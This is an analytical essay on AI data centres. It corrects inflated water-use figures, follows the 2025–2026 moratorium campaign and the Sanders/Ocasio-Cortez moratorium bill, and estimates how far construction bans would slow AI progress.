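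An average like that hides large regional differences. The West and Southwest have about 20% of the country's servers but account for around 70% of the industry's "water scarcity footprint", a measure that gives each litre more weight where water is short. Nearly all of data centres' direct water use comes from municipal drinking supplies. A data centre that may have little effect on its neighbours in a wet region would compete with them for water during a drought in Arizona.

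Farid and colleagues simulated the same AI requests at data centres in different places. After they adjusted for local water stress, water use per request varied almost twelvefold. Much of that range reflects the weighting they chose, which can count one litre as up to eleven, but any reasonable weighting would rank the places in the same order. Companies can also save water by cooling without evaporation, though this usually takes more electricity. Google made that choice in Cerrillos, and whether it is an improvement depends on how dry the district is and how clean its electricity is.

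Some alarming stories about data centres' water use have turned out to be about something else. Masley describes a widely read headline that connected a data centre's "guzzling" with a household's dry taps. The story was about the data centre's construction, not the water it used once it was running, and Masley is right that most readers would have drawn the wrong conclusion. The household still had good reason to complain about the project, but the complaint was a reason to regulate construction rather than cooling.

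### Inflated figures

The common claim that every prompt uses a bottle of water is 10 to 50 times too high. Farid and colleagues trace it to an estimate that 10 to 50 medium-length answers use about 500 millilitres in total. That estimate was for GPT-3, and according to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has since fallen at least tenfold each year.

OK Energy Today gives a much larger number. It reports that more than 230 environmental organisations, calling for a national moratorium, cited projections that AI data centres could consume up to 6.4 trillion gallons of water a year by 2027. Farid and colleagues give the usual scholarly projection for that year, which is 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres. A cubic metre is 1,000 litres or about 264 American gallons, so the two versions compare as follows:

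- 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres is 4.2 to 6.6 trillion litres.
- 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres is 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons.
- 6.4 trillion gallons is about 24 billion cubic metres.

The reported figure is therefore almost four times the top of the range. A figure of 6.4 trillion litres would be well within it, so the most likely explanation is that somebody wrote "gallons" instead of "litres". The coalition may not have made the mistake, because OK Energy Today was summarising a report in *The Guardian* and it could have happened at any stage.

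"Consume up to 6.4 trillion gallons" appears to use the wrong verb as well as the wrong unit. The projection comes from *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, by Pengfei Li, Shaolei Ren and colleagues, and is for water withdrawn, much of it by power stations. A power station that takes cooling water from a river usually returns most of it, warmer than before. Water consumed is the much smaller amount that evaporates or is otherwise lost to the local supply.

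Similar mistakes have lasted for years. Karen Hao, who wrote the 2019 article comparing an AI model with five cars, later claimed in her book *Empire of AI* that Google's planned data centre in Cerrillos could use more than a thousand times as much water as the district's residents. Masley found that the comparison confused litres with cubic metres, and Hao corrected it. The residents' own campaign figure did not depend on this mistake and was still alarming.

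The comparison with five cars has proved harder to correct. Tubaro repeated it in 2025, six years after Strubell and colleagues published it, as a finding about training a single language model. Masley counts 2,730 citations of the original paper and 1,613 of the later paper that corrected it. Many researchers therefore know about the error, but Masley found hardly any media coverage of the correction. Jeff Dean, a senior Google scientist, publicly asked the lead author to stop using the estimate.

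### Why Masley wants AI safety advocates to avoid bad statistics

Masley thinks there are serious downsides to leaving false claims about water unchallenged, though he gets asked why he doesn't just agree with them. Such claims might seem to help AI safety advocates by turning people against AI companies.

His main argument is about trust. AI safety advocates ask people to believe something very strange, that machines may become powerful enough to endanger civilisation within their lifetimes. Few listeners can check this claim, so they have to judge whether the speaker is careful and honest. But they can check a claim about water, and if they find that an advocate repeated a figure known to be false, they have good reason to doubt what the advocate says about superintelligence too.

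Extreme beliefs make the problem worse, because people often use them to excuse breaking ordinary rules. If you think that everyone may die, using a misleading statistic to prevent it can seem like a minor wrong. Listeners know this, so Masley thinks advocates must show repeatedly that they don't treat their fears as permission to mislead. He imagines people in the 1930s who have realised that nuclear weapons are possible. If each group used rhetorical tricks to spread its own theory of the danger, others would copy the method, and society would be less able to change its mind as evidence arrived.

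Masley also worries that the bad statistics lead people to underestimate AI. Someone who thinks a prompt is an outrageous waste of energy will find it hard to believe that the same prompt can do something powerful. Some people he met had avoided chatbots entirely for environmental reasons, so they had not seen how quickly the models were improving, which he considers the easiest argument for taking the risks seriously. False claims may also attract people who will not question a convenient number, and such supporters are little help to a movement that has to make judgements under great uncertainty.

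As far as he knows, no AI safety group promotes the misleading water figures, and nobody senior in his movement has asked him to keep quiet about them. He doesn't suggest shunning people who have believed them.

The argument is plausible, but Masley offers it as speculation and has not measured how much trust advocates lose by using a false statistic. One sympathetic reader replied that critics spread invented stories about effective altruists despite the movement's commitment to accuracy, and doubted that public debate rewards honesty at all. This reply weakens the claim that honesty helps a cause, but not the simpler point that people misled into supporting a cause have not really agreed to it and may leave when they find out.

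The risk is greater for an alliance than for a movement acting alone, because partners share platforms and reporters quote them together. An AI safety group that signs a joint letter becomes responsible for every number in it.

### What accuracy does not settle

Environmental groups can accept all of this and still object to how Masley uses the numbers. He thinks that residents who knew the full costs and benefits of a data centre would usually choose to have it. But he favours dividing total harm by the number of users, which doesn't show how much harm falls on someone who lives beside a gas turbine. Hundreds of millions of people may each get a small benefit from a campus while a few thousand neighbours breathe the exhaust. Environmental justice groups exist largely because the same communities have so often borne the harm from projects justified this way.

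The companies share the blame for poor estimates. Fewer than a third of data centre operators measure how efficiently they use water, according to research cited by Farid and colleagues, and operators rarely separate the water they use on site from the water used to generate their electricity. Campaigners who have no figures for a particular project must estimate or say nothing. This is a good defence of an uncertain estimate, provided the campaigner gives the range and explains where it came from, but it does not excuse an error in converting litres to gallons.

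Reasoning from the energy of a single prompt also leaves out growth in total use. Efficiency gains limited that growth for a time. Between 2010 and 2018, computing in the world's data centres rose by about 550%, while their electricity use rose by only 6%. Masley cites a 1999 *Forbes* article, "Dig More Coal — The PCs are Coming", as an early example of alarm based on large numbers without context. But Farid and colleagues cite a projection that American data centres, which used 176 TWh in 2023, could use 325 to 580 TWh by 2028. Cheaper prompts have encouraged people to send more of them and companies to offer more demanding products.

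Masley concedes that AI will use more energy than earlier digital products did, but argues that if people find computing so valuable, the industry should be allowed to grow to meet demand. An environmentalist may reply that customers do not pay for all the pollution their demand causes. Both sides can use accurate figures and still disagree about who should pay for that pollution and how much AI is worth.

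Environmental and AI safety advocates could both ask for better data on data centres' energy use. The IEA wants technology companies to disclose their energy use more systematically so that utilities can plan for it. Residents could use the same information to challenge a permit. AI safety advocates could use a public record of which sites draw the most power to help find where companies are training their most capable models, because that training requires enormous amounts of power.

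## The moratorium campaign and the bill that joined both sets of demands

Better data on energy use would help both movements, but the demand that reached Congress was simply to stop building data centers. Food & Water Watch brought that demand to Congress in December 2025, mainly on environmental grounds. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders turned it into a bill, which he justified mainly with warnings about jobs and AI itself.

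### Climate groups join a fight that residents had started

Residents had held up many data centres before the national campaign began. A WIRED report republished by Mother Jones cites an estimate that community opposition stalled or cancelled $98 billion of projects in the second quarter of 2025. In *The data center backlash that's uniting America* (Engelfried, 2026), Michél Legendre of the Dogwood Alliance, a forest protection group, says the scale of the proposals caught many organisations "kind of flat-footed". Communities had to do the first organising themselves.

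The climate movement had staff, volunteers and experience of long campaigns, but its own agenda had stalled. When the Green New Deal Network closed in December 2025, its members said the conditions in which they had founded it had "fundamentally changed". The federal government was hostile and the public was more worried about the cost of living. Data centres were a promising issue because a town council can block one without help from Washington, and many opponents are worried about their electricity bills.

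Saul Levin had started a group chat before the network closed. By June 2026 the chat was more than a year old and had about 350 members in 40 states, Yoder reported, and Levin was making a podcast about the members' campaigns. Local branches of the Sunrise Movement were organising against data centres in Dallas, Denver, Pittsburgh and Lansing, Michigan.

Climate groups could join the moratorium campaign over their existing concern about emissions. In Washington state, new gas infrastructure for AI data centres could add 13.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about 14% of the state's current emissions. State law requires a 95% cut in emissions from 1990 levels by 2050.

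In Seattle, 350 Seattle and other local groups held public discussions about data centres in autumn 2025, before anyone had announced a large project in the city. They expected to support towns in the centre of the state. In April 2026, residents learned that four companies wanted to build at least five large data centres in Seattle, which together would use about a third as much power as the city does on a typical day. The city council voted unanimously for a moratorium in June, making Seattle the largest American city to have one. Nivi Achanta, who runs a local climate group, told Yoder that the campaign was "a very good on-ramp" for people who felt powerless.

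Levin says organisers do not mind whether a neighbour objects to the emissions, the ugliness or AI itself, as long as everyone opposes the project. Shared opposition is enough to defeat a planning application. But a national law also has to set out what it prohibits and when the prohibition ends, and people's reasons for objecting matter to both decisions.

### From "Within Bounds" to a national halt

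*Within Bounds*, the Green Screen Coalition's statement for the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, was an early joint demand for limits. More than 100 organisations signed it, including Amnesty International, Friends of the Earth US and the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. One of its fifteen demands was that governments place "moratoria or caps on the energy demand of data centres". The others would allow some growth, for example if companies added new renewable power and left enough water and land for people.

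One signatory, the Existential Risk Observatory, informs the public about threats to humanity's survival, including AI. Its support is an early case of an AI safety group endorsing environmental limits on the industry, but the environmental groups endorsed nothing in return, because the statement contains no demand about loss of human control. The statement it signed also cited the IEA for the possibility that data centres would use more than 1,000 TWh in 2026, but the agency now expects them to reach roughly that level in 2030.

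On 8 December 2025, Food & Water Watch went further with a letter asking Congress for a national moratorium on new data centres. The organisers counted more than 230 supporting organisations. Milman (2025) described them all as environmental groups in *More than 200 environmental groups demand halt to new US data centers*, but Energy Central also lists Progressive Democrats of America and the Seattle branch of the Democratic Socialists of America. The letter justified the moratorium by citing threats to "economic, environmental, climate and water security".

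Sanders endorsed a moratorium eight days later. Davidson (2025), in *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*, reported that he was probably the first member of Congress to do so, and that he cited AI's effects on employment and children's development. He shared the groups' demand but emphasised different reasons from the start.

In a letter of 11 June 2026, more than 520 signatories asked for a halt to the approval and construction of hyperscale data centres. Support had more than doubled in six months, but the signatories want different things from a moratorium. Third Act, a climate group for older Americans, wants a delay that gives "necessary time to get it right". Emily Wurth of Food & Water Watch said the country should consider "not how, but if" the industry can operate responsibly, so for her a moratorium might become permanent.

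Her colleague Thomas Meyer gave Yoder an explanation for why the Sierra Club and other large groups did not sign. He said that some organisations follow Democratic leaders, many of whom, such as Governor Gretchen Whitmer of Michigan, have welcomed data centres. Meyer saw something similar a decade ago in campaigns against fracking. However, he works for a competing group, and the Sierra Club's belief that data centres can run on clean power is reason enough not to sign.

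On the day of the June letter, Food & Water Watch and its partners launched the Stop Data Centers Coalition. Eight organisations coordinate it, according to *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech's AI Data Centers* (Food & Water Watch, 2026). They include Third Act, GreenLatinos, MediaJustice and the North Carolina Environmental Justice Network, which had helped to pass at least 17 local moratoria. None of the eight is an AI safety group, yet the coalition asks its supporters to lobby for the Sanders bill, which rests largely on AI safety arguments.

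AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* gives a separate reason for a national halt, which is that a company that meets resistance in one place can build nearby. After opposition in Memphis, a developer moved a project across the state line into Mississippi, where it would affect the same air and water. The institute therefore wants a federal moratorium with a fixed end date and a clause to protect stricter state and local rules, both of which the Sanders bill lacks.

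### The reasons in the bill

Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 25 March 2026. The bill's "findings", which give reasons but impose no duties, begin with statements by or about ten prominent people. Six concern workers losing their jobs to AI or robots. In one of these, Jim Farley, the chief executive of Ford, predicts that AI will eliminate half of American white-collar jobs within a decade. Larry Ellison of Oracle expects constant recording to keep citizens "on their best behavior". Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI will "wipe us out" at 10 to 20 percent.

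Only the last of the ten findings deals with the physical effects of a data centre. It describes the one Mark Zuckerberg is building in Louisiana, which is the size of Manhattan and will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans. The findings do not mention climate change, water or pollution, but they include the personal fortunes of Zuckerberg and four other billionaires, in keeping with Sanders's long campaign against concentrated wealth.

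Sanders then quotes people who have called for regulation or a pause, relying heavily on the AI safety movement. He quotes at length from the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, which asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He also cites a later statement, organised by the same institute, in which Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

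These sources support a pause better than they support this bill. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said they would favour slowing down if others did too, and Sanders includes that condition when he quotes them. But his bill would stop American construction whatever other countries did. The 2023 letter was about training, and nothing in the findings explains why stopping construction would stop training.

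### What the bill would stop

From the day the bill became law, nobody could start or continue constructing or upgrading an "artificial intelligence data center". Companies could keep operating the ones they had. A site, including adjoining sites under common ownership, would count if it met either of these tests:

- The owner uses it to develop or operate AI models "at scale", whatever its power demand.
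- It has a peak load above 20 megawatts, and it can either deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or cool its hardware with liquid piped to the components or surrounding them.

A data center drawing 20 megawatts uses as much power as about 17,500 average American households, or a fiftieth as much as a one-gigawatt campus. AI chips run hot and companies pack them tightly, so their racks need much more power than ordinary ones and often need liquid cooling. The physical test would make it harder for a developer to avoid the halt by claiming that a building had some other purpose. It would also cover some buildings that really did have another purpose, such as one housing a large supercomputer for weather forecasting, but not a warehouse full of ordinary air-cooled storage servers.

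The bill does not define "at scale", so a regulator or court would have to decide how large a site must be to count. It also does not distinguish training from inference. Advocates of a pause would see that as a weakness, because a company could keep training new models with the chips it already had. The ban on upgrading might matter more to these advocates than the ban on new buildings. The bill does not define "upgrading" either, but if the word covers replacing old chips with faster ones, companies could not easily get round the halt by refitting existing sites.

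### What would end the halt

The moratorium would last until Congress passed one or more laws that met all the conditions below and expressly ended it.

| What the new laws must ensure | Whose demand it mainly meets |
|---|---|
| The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release | AI safety advocates, privacy and civil rights groups |
| Workers share in the gains, with policies to prevent job losses | Labour groups |
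| New data centres do not raise consumers' utility bills | Residents and consumer groups |
| New data centres do not worsen climate change or harm the environment | Environmental groups |
| Affected communities can approve or reject a project | Residents and environmental justice groups |
| New data centres receive no government subsidy | Opponents of corporate subsidies |
| New data centres create union jobs with strong labour standards | Unions |

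The environmental groups' demands are therefore much more prominent in the binding part of the bill than in its findings. The bill would also make it harder to reach a settlement that satisfied one movement and abandoned the other. A company with a solar-powered site in the desert could not build there until the government had a system for reviewing AI products. Even with a strict review system in place, the company could not build if its data centre would raise the neighbours' utility bills.

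That protection depends on continued political support, because one Congress cannot bind the next. A later majority could guarantee electricity prices, repeal the moratorium and ignore the other conditions. Each condition also gives some legislators another reason to vote against the bill. A senator who wants cleaner data centres may not support compulsory union agreements or federal approval of every AI product.

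The condition on AI products resembles the rules for medicines, which companies must show to be safe and effective before selling. The government would have to ensure that a product does not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity". The word "released" is a problem for AI safety advocates, because a company that sets copies of a new model to work on its own research, as in the scenario many of them fear, has not released anything. Congress could write the later law to cover internal use, but the bill does not require it to.

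The bill's environmental condition does not specify which supplies of clean power would be good enough. The Sierra Club could reasonably argue that a data centre with its own new wind farm does not worsen climate change, but by Meyer's reasoning about the Oregon solar farm, one that buys existing clean power does. Environmental groups that disagree about the remedy could therefore all support the wording and resume their argument when Congress drafted the details.

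### Public reports and exports

The bill would also require the energy secretary to publish a quarterly report on each AI data centre, covering water, energy, emissions, air quality at the site boundary, wastewater, cooling chemicals, noise, jobs, and agreements over land and utilities. The secretary could inspect sites and issue subpoenas to check the information. Campaigners who have had to rely on estimates would get nearly everything they have asked for. AI safety advocates would get less, because nobody would have to report which models a company trains at a site or how much compute it uses for them.

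The last part of the bill, on export controls, would require the commerce secretary to ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training or running AI at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those that would end the American moratorium. Since those laws would include community consent and labour protections as well as product review, few countries, if any, would qualify at first, and Britain would have to pass new laws to do so.

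The export ban's purpose is similar to the AI Now Institute's reason for wanting federal action. If a developer can avoid one town's rules by moving to the next, it can avoid a national moratorium by moving abroad. An export ban would make that harder, but it would not stop a country from making its own chips. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, 2026) nevertheless promised that the bill would "stop a global race" to replace workers or to build an AI that destroys the planet.

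### Who shaped the bill, and how its sponsors presented it

Food & Water Watch advised Sanders's office on the moratorium, according to the WIRED report. Mitch Jones, the group's policy and litigation director, said of the bill's focus on AI safety, "It makes sense to me." The group had also helped write a moratorium bill in New York, where the argument was about energy and the environment instead.

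Sen. Bernie Sanders changed the order of his reasons according to the occasion. On 23 February, in a statement from his office responding to a moratorium announced by the mayor of Denver, he began with land, water and electricity costs and called the environmental concerns "very real". He then turned to the loss of tens of millions of jobs, and finally to experts' fears that AI could become smarter than humans and escape their control.

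Sanders's office nearly reversed the order in its announcement of 25 March. It introduced the bill as a "reasonable pause to the development of AI to ensure the safety of humanity", and put electricity prices and the environment last among the three safeguards the bill would require. The phrase "pause to the development of AI" is broader than the bill, which would pause data centre construction but would not order anyone to stop developing a model. A supporter who read only the announcement could think Sanders had proposed the pause that AI safety advocates want.

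Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, his partner in the House, relied more on harms that people can already see. She cited rising electricity bills, sexual deepfakes and immigration agents' use of AI for surveillance. She also spoke of the "existential harm AI poses to our society", which sounds like AI safety language but need not mean extinction.

Ocasio-Cortez's office softened the language when she introduced the House version on 24 June. The March announcement had listed "the future of humanity" among the things to protect. In *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office, 2026), the corresponding phrase is "long-term economic and social stability". The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) keeps the original words and the same findings, so the change affected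 only the publicity. André Carson, a cosponsor, went further in the same direction, speaking of jobs and of grocery, gas and housing costs in *Carson Introduces Data Center Moratorium Bill* (Rep. André Carson's office, 2026).

Journalists also differed about what the bill was for. *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by PBS News, opened by describing safeguards for workers, consumers and the environment. WIRED noted that the bill's attention to AI safety set it apart from many of the state proposals.

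### What the states did

At least 15 states had considered a pause by July 2026, and at least 100 localities had approved one, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). Both Democrats and Republicans proposed state pauses. Republicans introduced Oklahoma's bill, and Georgia's had bipartisan sponsors.

Maine nearly became the first state with a moratorium. Its legislature voted to bar permits for large data centres until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill because it made no exception for one project with strong local support. Her objection is awkward for campaigners who want communities to decide, because a moratorium without exceptions also blocks data centres that communities want.

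New York's legislature passed a one-year data center moratorium on 4 June, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, as Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reports. Food & Water Watch and its allies urged Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it. On 14 July she instead imposed the country's first statewide moratorium by executive order. The legislature's version went further, according to The New York Times' *New York Enacts Nation's First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026).

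Under the order, state officials stop reviewing incomplete permit applications for data centres that use or could use at least 50 megawatts. The pause lasts up to a year while another department studies the environmental impact of data centres across the state (Beveridge & Diamond, *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*, 2026). Developers whose applications the state had already accepted as complete can still get permits (SiliconANGLE, *New York becomes first US state to impose a data center moratorium*, 2026).

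The order still affects a lot of proposed construction. By May 2026 developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to New York's grid (Linklaters, 2026), about a quarter of Britain's peak demand. Some of those projects will be too small or too far advanced for the order to stop, and others might never have gone ahead.

*Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (King, 2026) reports that Hochul's reasons were utility bills and natural resources. Her order also differs from the Sanders bill in almost every other respect. It covers only larger sites, it expires, and the state can meet its purpose by writing better environmental and energy rules. The order is environmental groups' biggest success at state level, but AI safety advocates gain at most a delay, because no AI company has to make its models safer before construction resumes.

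Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia proposed a similar moratorium for his state in August, after meeting people who lived near a planned OpenAI site. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reports that he would lift it for projects that did not raise bills, pollute or depend on secret agreements. None of these conditions concerns what OpenAI's models can do.

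### The federal bill at the end of 2026

Sanders's bill, S. 4214, went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day he introduced it. The House version, H.R. 9442, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and, because of the export ban, also to Foreign Affairs, according to the U.S. House of Representatives record. At the end of August, both bills were still in committee. LegiScan's *US SB4214* (2026) listed no cosponsors for Sanders's bill, while its *US HB9442* (2026) listed fourteen for Ocasio-Cortez's, all Democrats, including five added since June.

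Brookings attributes the lack of progress partly to members of both parties who fear losing ground to China. It also doubts that moratoria solve the underlying problem, because demand for compute will continue and residents will still need information and enforceable protections when construction resumes. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told WIRED that a moratorium would limit internet capacity, eliminate hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs and reduce local tax revenue. These objections apply more strongly to Sanders's open-ended halt than to New York's, which ends within a year and is easier to justify politically because it comes with a study and new rules.

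In November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to begin debate on a milder bill, which would speed up permits for energy and infrastructure projects and make data centre developers pay for the power and grid improvements they need (Greenwood, 2026, *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills*). The bill would meet one of the seven conditions in the Sanders bill, but it would also make construction easier.

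Support for a national moratorium grew in the same month, but not for Sanders's version. Josh Hawley of Missouri became the first Republican senator to call for one. His spokesperson said it should last until Congress guaranteed that electricity rates would not rise, according to a Washington Examiner report on VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley* page. Hawley has also investigated OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but he did not make AI safety a condition for resuming construction. On 9 December he introduced a bill for a one-year moratorium, according to KSHB 41's *Hawley introduces legislation to impose one-year moratorium on AI data centers* (2026).

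All these bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless both chambers pass them first. Edwards (2026) reported in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* that Democrats won control of both chambers in November. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has already called for a national moratorium and would normally become its chair. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez will have to reintroduce their bill, and a moratorium concerned only with electricity costs may attract more votes than one that also requires the government to approve AI products.

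## Whether blocking data centres would reduce the risk from AI

Even a moratorium tied only to electricity bills would stop construction, so some AI safety advocates would welcome it. They reason that more capable AI needs more compute, and compute needs buildings and electricity, so restricting those will slow AI down. Each step is partly true, but AI companies have ways around most of these constraints.

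### From electricity to more capable models

There is good evidence that compute and capability are linked. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, describes the two as strongly correlated. A company with more chips can train larger models and run more of the experiments through which researchers find better training methods. Epoch AI therefore expects progress to slow as new compute takes longer to obtain. Local opposition to data centres could add to the delay.

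In 2024 some effective altruists discussed whether to enlist the climate movement on this basis. The proposal relied on projections by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that AI could need the equivalent of 20% of American electricity production by 2028 and 100% by 2030. Supplying that much power in time would require burning a lot of fossil fuel, so anyone who wanted to cut emissions would have a reason to oppose the largest training runs. Climate groups had a large audience and decades of experience in getting governments to regulate polluting industries. They could also hold technology companies to their sustainability promises.

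The plan's main attraction was that people could support it without believing in superintelligence. Most politicians did not expect AI to transform the world, but they already understood emissions. The plan's supporters admitted that the two movements' goals might diverge. For example, climate groups might respond to the demand for power by asking for more clean energy instead of less AI.

Others thought the plan would fail when it mattered. Governments regularly put national security and economic competition ahead of the climate, and had done so even when climate change was higher on their agenda. A government that believed advanced AI was worth a large part of its electricity supply would be unlikely to give up the technology because activists protested. Someone who expected AI to make clean energy cheap might even accept ten years of doubled American emissions to get it. The plan's defenders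 replied that these objections would persuade only people who already believed in transformative AI, and that security interests could override safety arguments just as easily.

Two years later, the critics look right about Congress, where the Sanders bill has stalled, but too pessimistic about town councils, since local opponents have stopped many data centres. Aschenbrenner's projections also look too high. In later projections, all American data centres, including those that do no AI work, use the equivalent of roughly 8 to 13% of the country's electricity production in 2028.

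### What local opposition has stopped

Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* cites a national count by Heatmap Pro, a research service that monitors public officials, regulatory filings and local media. Developers cancelled at least 25 data centre projects in 2025 after local opposition, compared with six in 2024 and two in 2023. They cancelled 21 of the 25 in the second half of the year. The data centres cancelled in 2025 would have needed at least 4.7 gigawatts of power.

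Heatmap Pro counted 770 planned data centre projects and found local opponents contesting at least 99 of them. About 40% of projects that face sustained opposition end in cancellation. If that rate held for all 99, opponents would stop about 40 projects, or 5% of those planned.

Data centre cancellations rose sharply in 2026. By the end of September, developers had cancelled at least $260 billion of projects that had met sustained opposition, half of it in the previous three months, according to Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). The true total is probably higher, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. Developers cancelled about half of the projects that met a local backlash that year.

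Other trackers use different definitions and get different totals, but they also show opposition growing. Data Center Watch counted 48 projects worth $156 billion that opponents blocked or stalled in 2025. That is almost twice Heatmap Pro's number of cancellations, partly because it includes stalled projects, which can still go ahead. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports that another firm, Relae, counted 16 stopped projects in the third quarter of 2026.

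They are less useful for estimating how much compute the world has lost. Peter Freed, Meta's former director of energy strategy, told Heatmap that he expected only about 10% of projects under way to be completed, so many of the cancelled ones might have failed anyway for lack of power, customers or money. Money has also become harder to raise. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. If construction slows in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the slowdown was due to protesters and how much to nervous investors.

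Opponents also lose. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, and construction began weeks later, Fortune (2026) reports.

### Where blocked projects go

A developer who gives up on one town can try another. Understanding AI reports that one developer withdrew a project in Matthews, North Carolina, then proposed a similar one a hundred miles north in Stokes County. A reader objected that the second project was more than a substitute, since it would cover 1,800 acres instead of 120 and stand beside a coal power station. If the reader is right, the Matthews residents' success may have left the climate worse off.

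Masley thinks most state-level opposition will only change where companies build. Data centres used for training need little more than electricity and empty land, and land is not scarce. He reckons all the data centre buildings of 2028 would fit into an area the size of Disney World. Power is harder to find, but when one county rejects a project, others usually compete to host it. His impression is that the large AI companies rarely fight local opponents and spend little on countering the backlash, which suggests to him that the opposition does not worry them much.

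The same thing can happen between countries. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser, who works on AI policy at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, discusses Singapore's pause on new data centres from 2019 to 2022. The pause did not stop construction elsewhere in the region, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon have together committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. The example does not show how many of those data centres companies would otherwise have put in Singapore, a small country with little spare land.

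In *Power, Politics, and the Changing Geography of America's Data Centers*, however, Jamison (2026) expects developers who move to end up in less suitable places, where they will pay more and wait longer for electricity. Jamison, writing for the generally pro-market American Enterprise Institute, regards this as a harm to AI's customers, but an AI safety advocate could regard the delay as a small gain. Neither Masley nor Jamison measures what proportion of blocked projects developers build elsewhere, although the effect of a local ban depends largely on that proportion.

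### Existing computers, and the choice between training and inference

A ban on construction leaves existing data centres running, and their owners can still choose how to use them. If compute became scarce, a company could raise its prices, limit customers' use of its models, and give the freed chips to its researchers. Epoch AI estimates that even if investment in compute slows, the leading companies could keep increasing the compute in their training runs fivefold each year for another one or two years by shifting compute from other work.

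Masley calls this a bad trade for safety, because the public would get slower, more expensive AI and see less of what it can do, while the training runs that worry him continued. A company cannot keep cutting other work to protect training forever, because customers pay for the research and there is eventually nothing else to cut. Epoch AI also expects growth in training to slow at that point. A halt of several years might therefore affect training far more than a one-year halt, which companies could largely wait out.

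How much compute companies could shift from serving customers to training depends on figures they do not publish. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) illustrates what a company might disclose with a hypothetical example in which 64% of compute goes to research on making models more capable and 19% to serving customers. Taking every chip away from customers would increase that company's research compute by less than a third. If actual companies divide their compute similarly, shifting chips from inference might protect training from a shortage for less time than Masley supposes.

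Companies can also improve their models without new data centres. Researchers find more efficient training methods, and engineers write software that lets an existing model use tools, check its work or divide a task among many copies. A shortage of compute would slow but not stop the experiments behind some of these improvements.

The effect also depends on which data centres opponents block. Masley knows of no case of them blocking one of the dozen or so campuses where he thinks frontier training happens. Companies often build these far from large numbers of angry neighbours, although xAI's Colossus in Memphis is an exception. His count is rough, but the size of the cancelled projects is consistent with his claim. The 25 that developers cancelled in 2025 averaged about 190 megawatts, less than a fifth of a one-gigawatt campus.

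Texas provides similar evidence. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott told state regulators to stop approving new grid connections for data centres until they had audited pending projects, according to Fortune. Within ten days his office said that applications from Google, Meta, Oracle, OpenAI and others met the state's rules on water and electricity and could proceed, Industrial Info Resources reports. A pause that screens projects for water and power use is likely to let through the companies that AI safety advocates worry about most, because those companies can afford to comply.

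### How long one state's ban would delay AI

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, has estimated that if one state banned data centres for a year, it would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, or about a thousandth of a year. Masley quotes the estimate without the calculation behind it. He adds that it assumes nobody would build the blocked data centres elsewhere, which he considers unrealistic.

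A simple calculation shows what the answer depends on. Suppose that a ban removes a fraction *s* of the compute the world would otherwise have had, that total compute doubles every ten months, and that AI progress depends on compute alone. The delay is then the time it takes to grow back the missing part:

delay = 10 months × log₂(1 / (1 − *s*))

If the world's compute doubles every ten months, losing 1% of it would delay its growth by about four and a half days. That growth rate is an assumption based on a related figure. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

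To apply this to real states, suppose also that the world would have had 100 gigawatts of AI data centres, and that a tenth of a state's planned capacity would have opened, in line with Freed's guess. New York had requests for nearly 12 gigawatts when Governor Hochul imposed her moratorium. In Texas, governor-elect Gina Hinojosa promised a complete pause. *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (Heatmap News, 2026) estimates that it could affect up to 88.4 gigawatts.

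| State | Planned capacity | Capacity held back for a year | Delay if none is built elsewhere | Delay if three quarters is built elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 12 GW | 1.2 GW | 5 days | 1 day |
| Texas | 88 GW | 8.8 GW | 40 days | 10 days |

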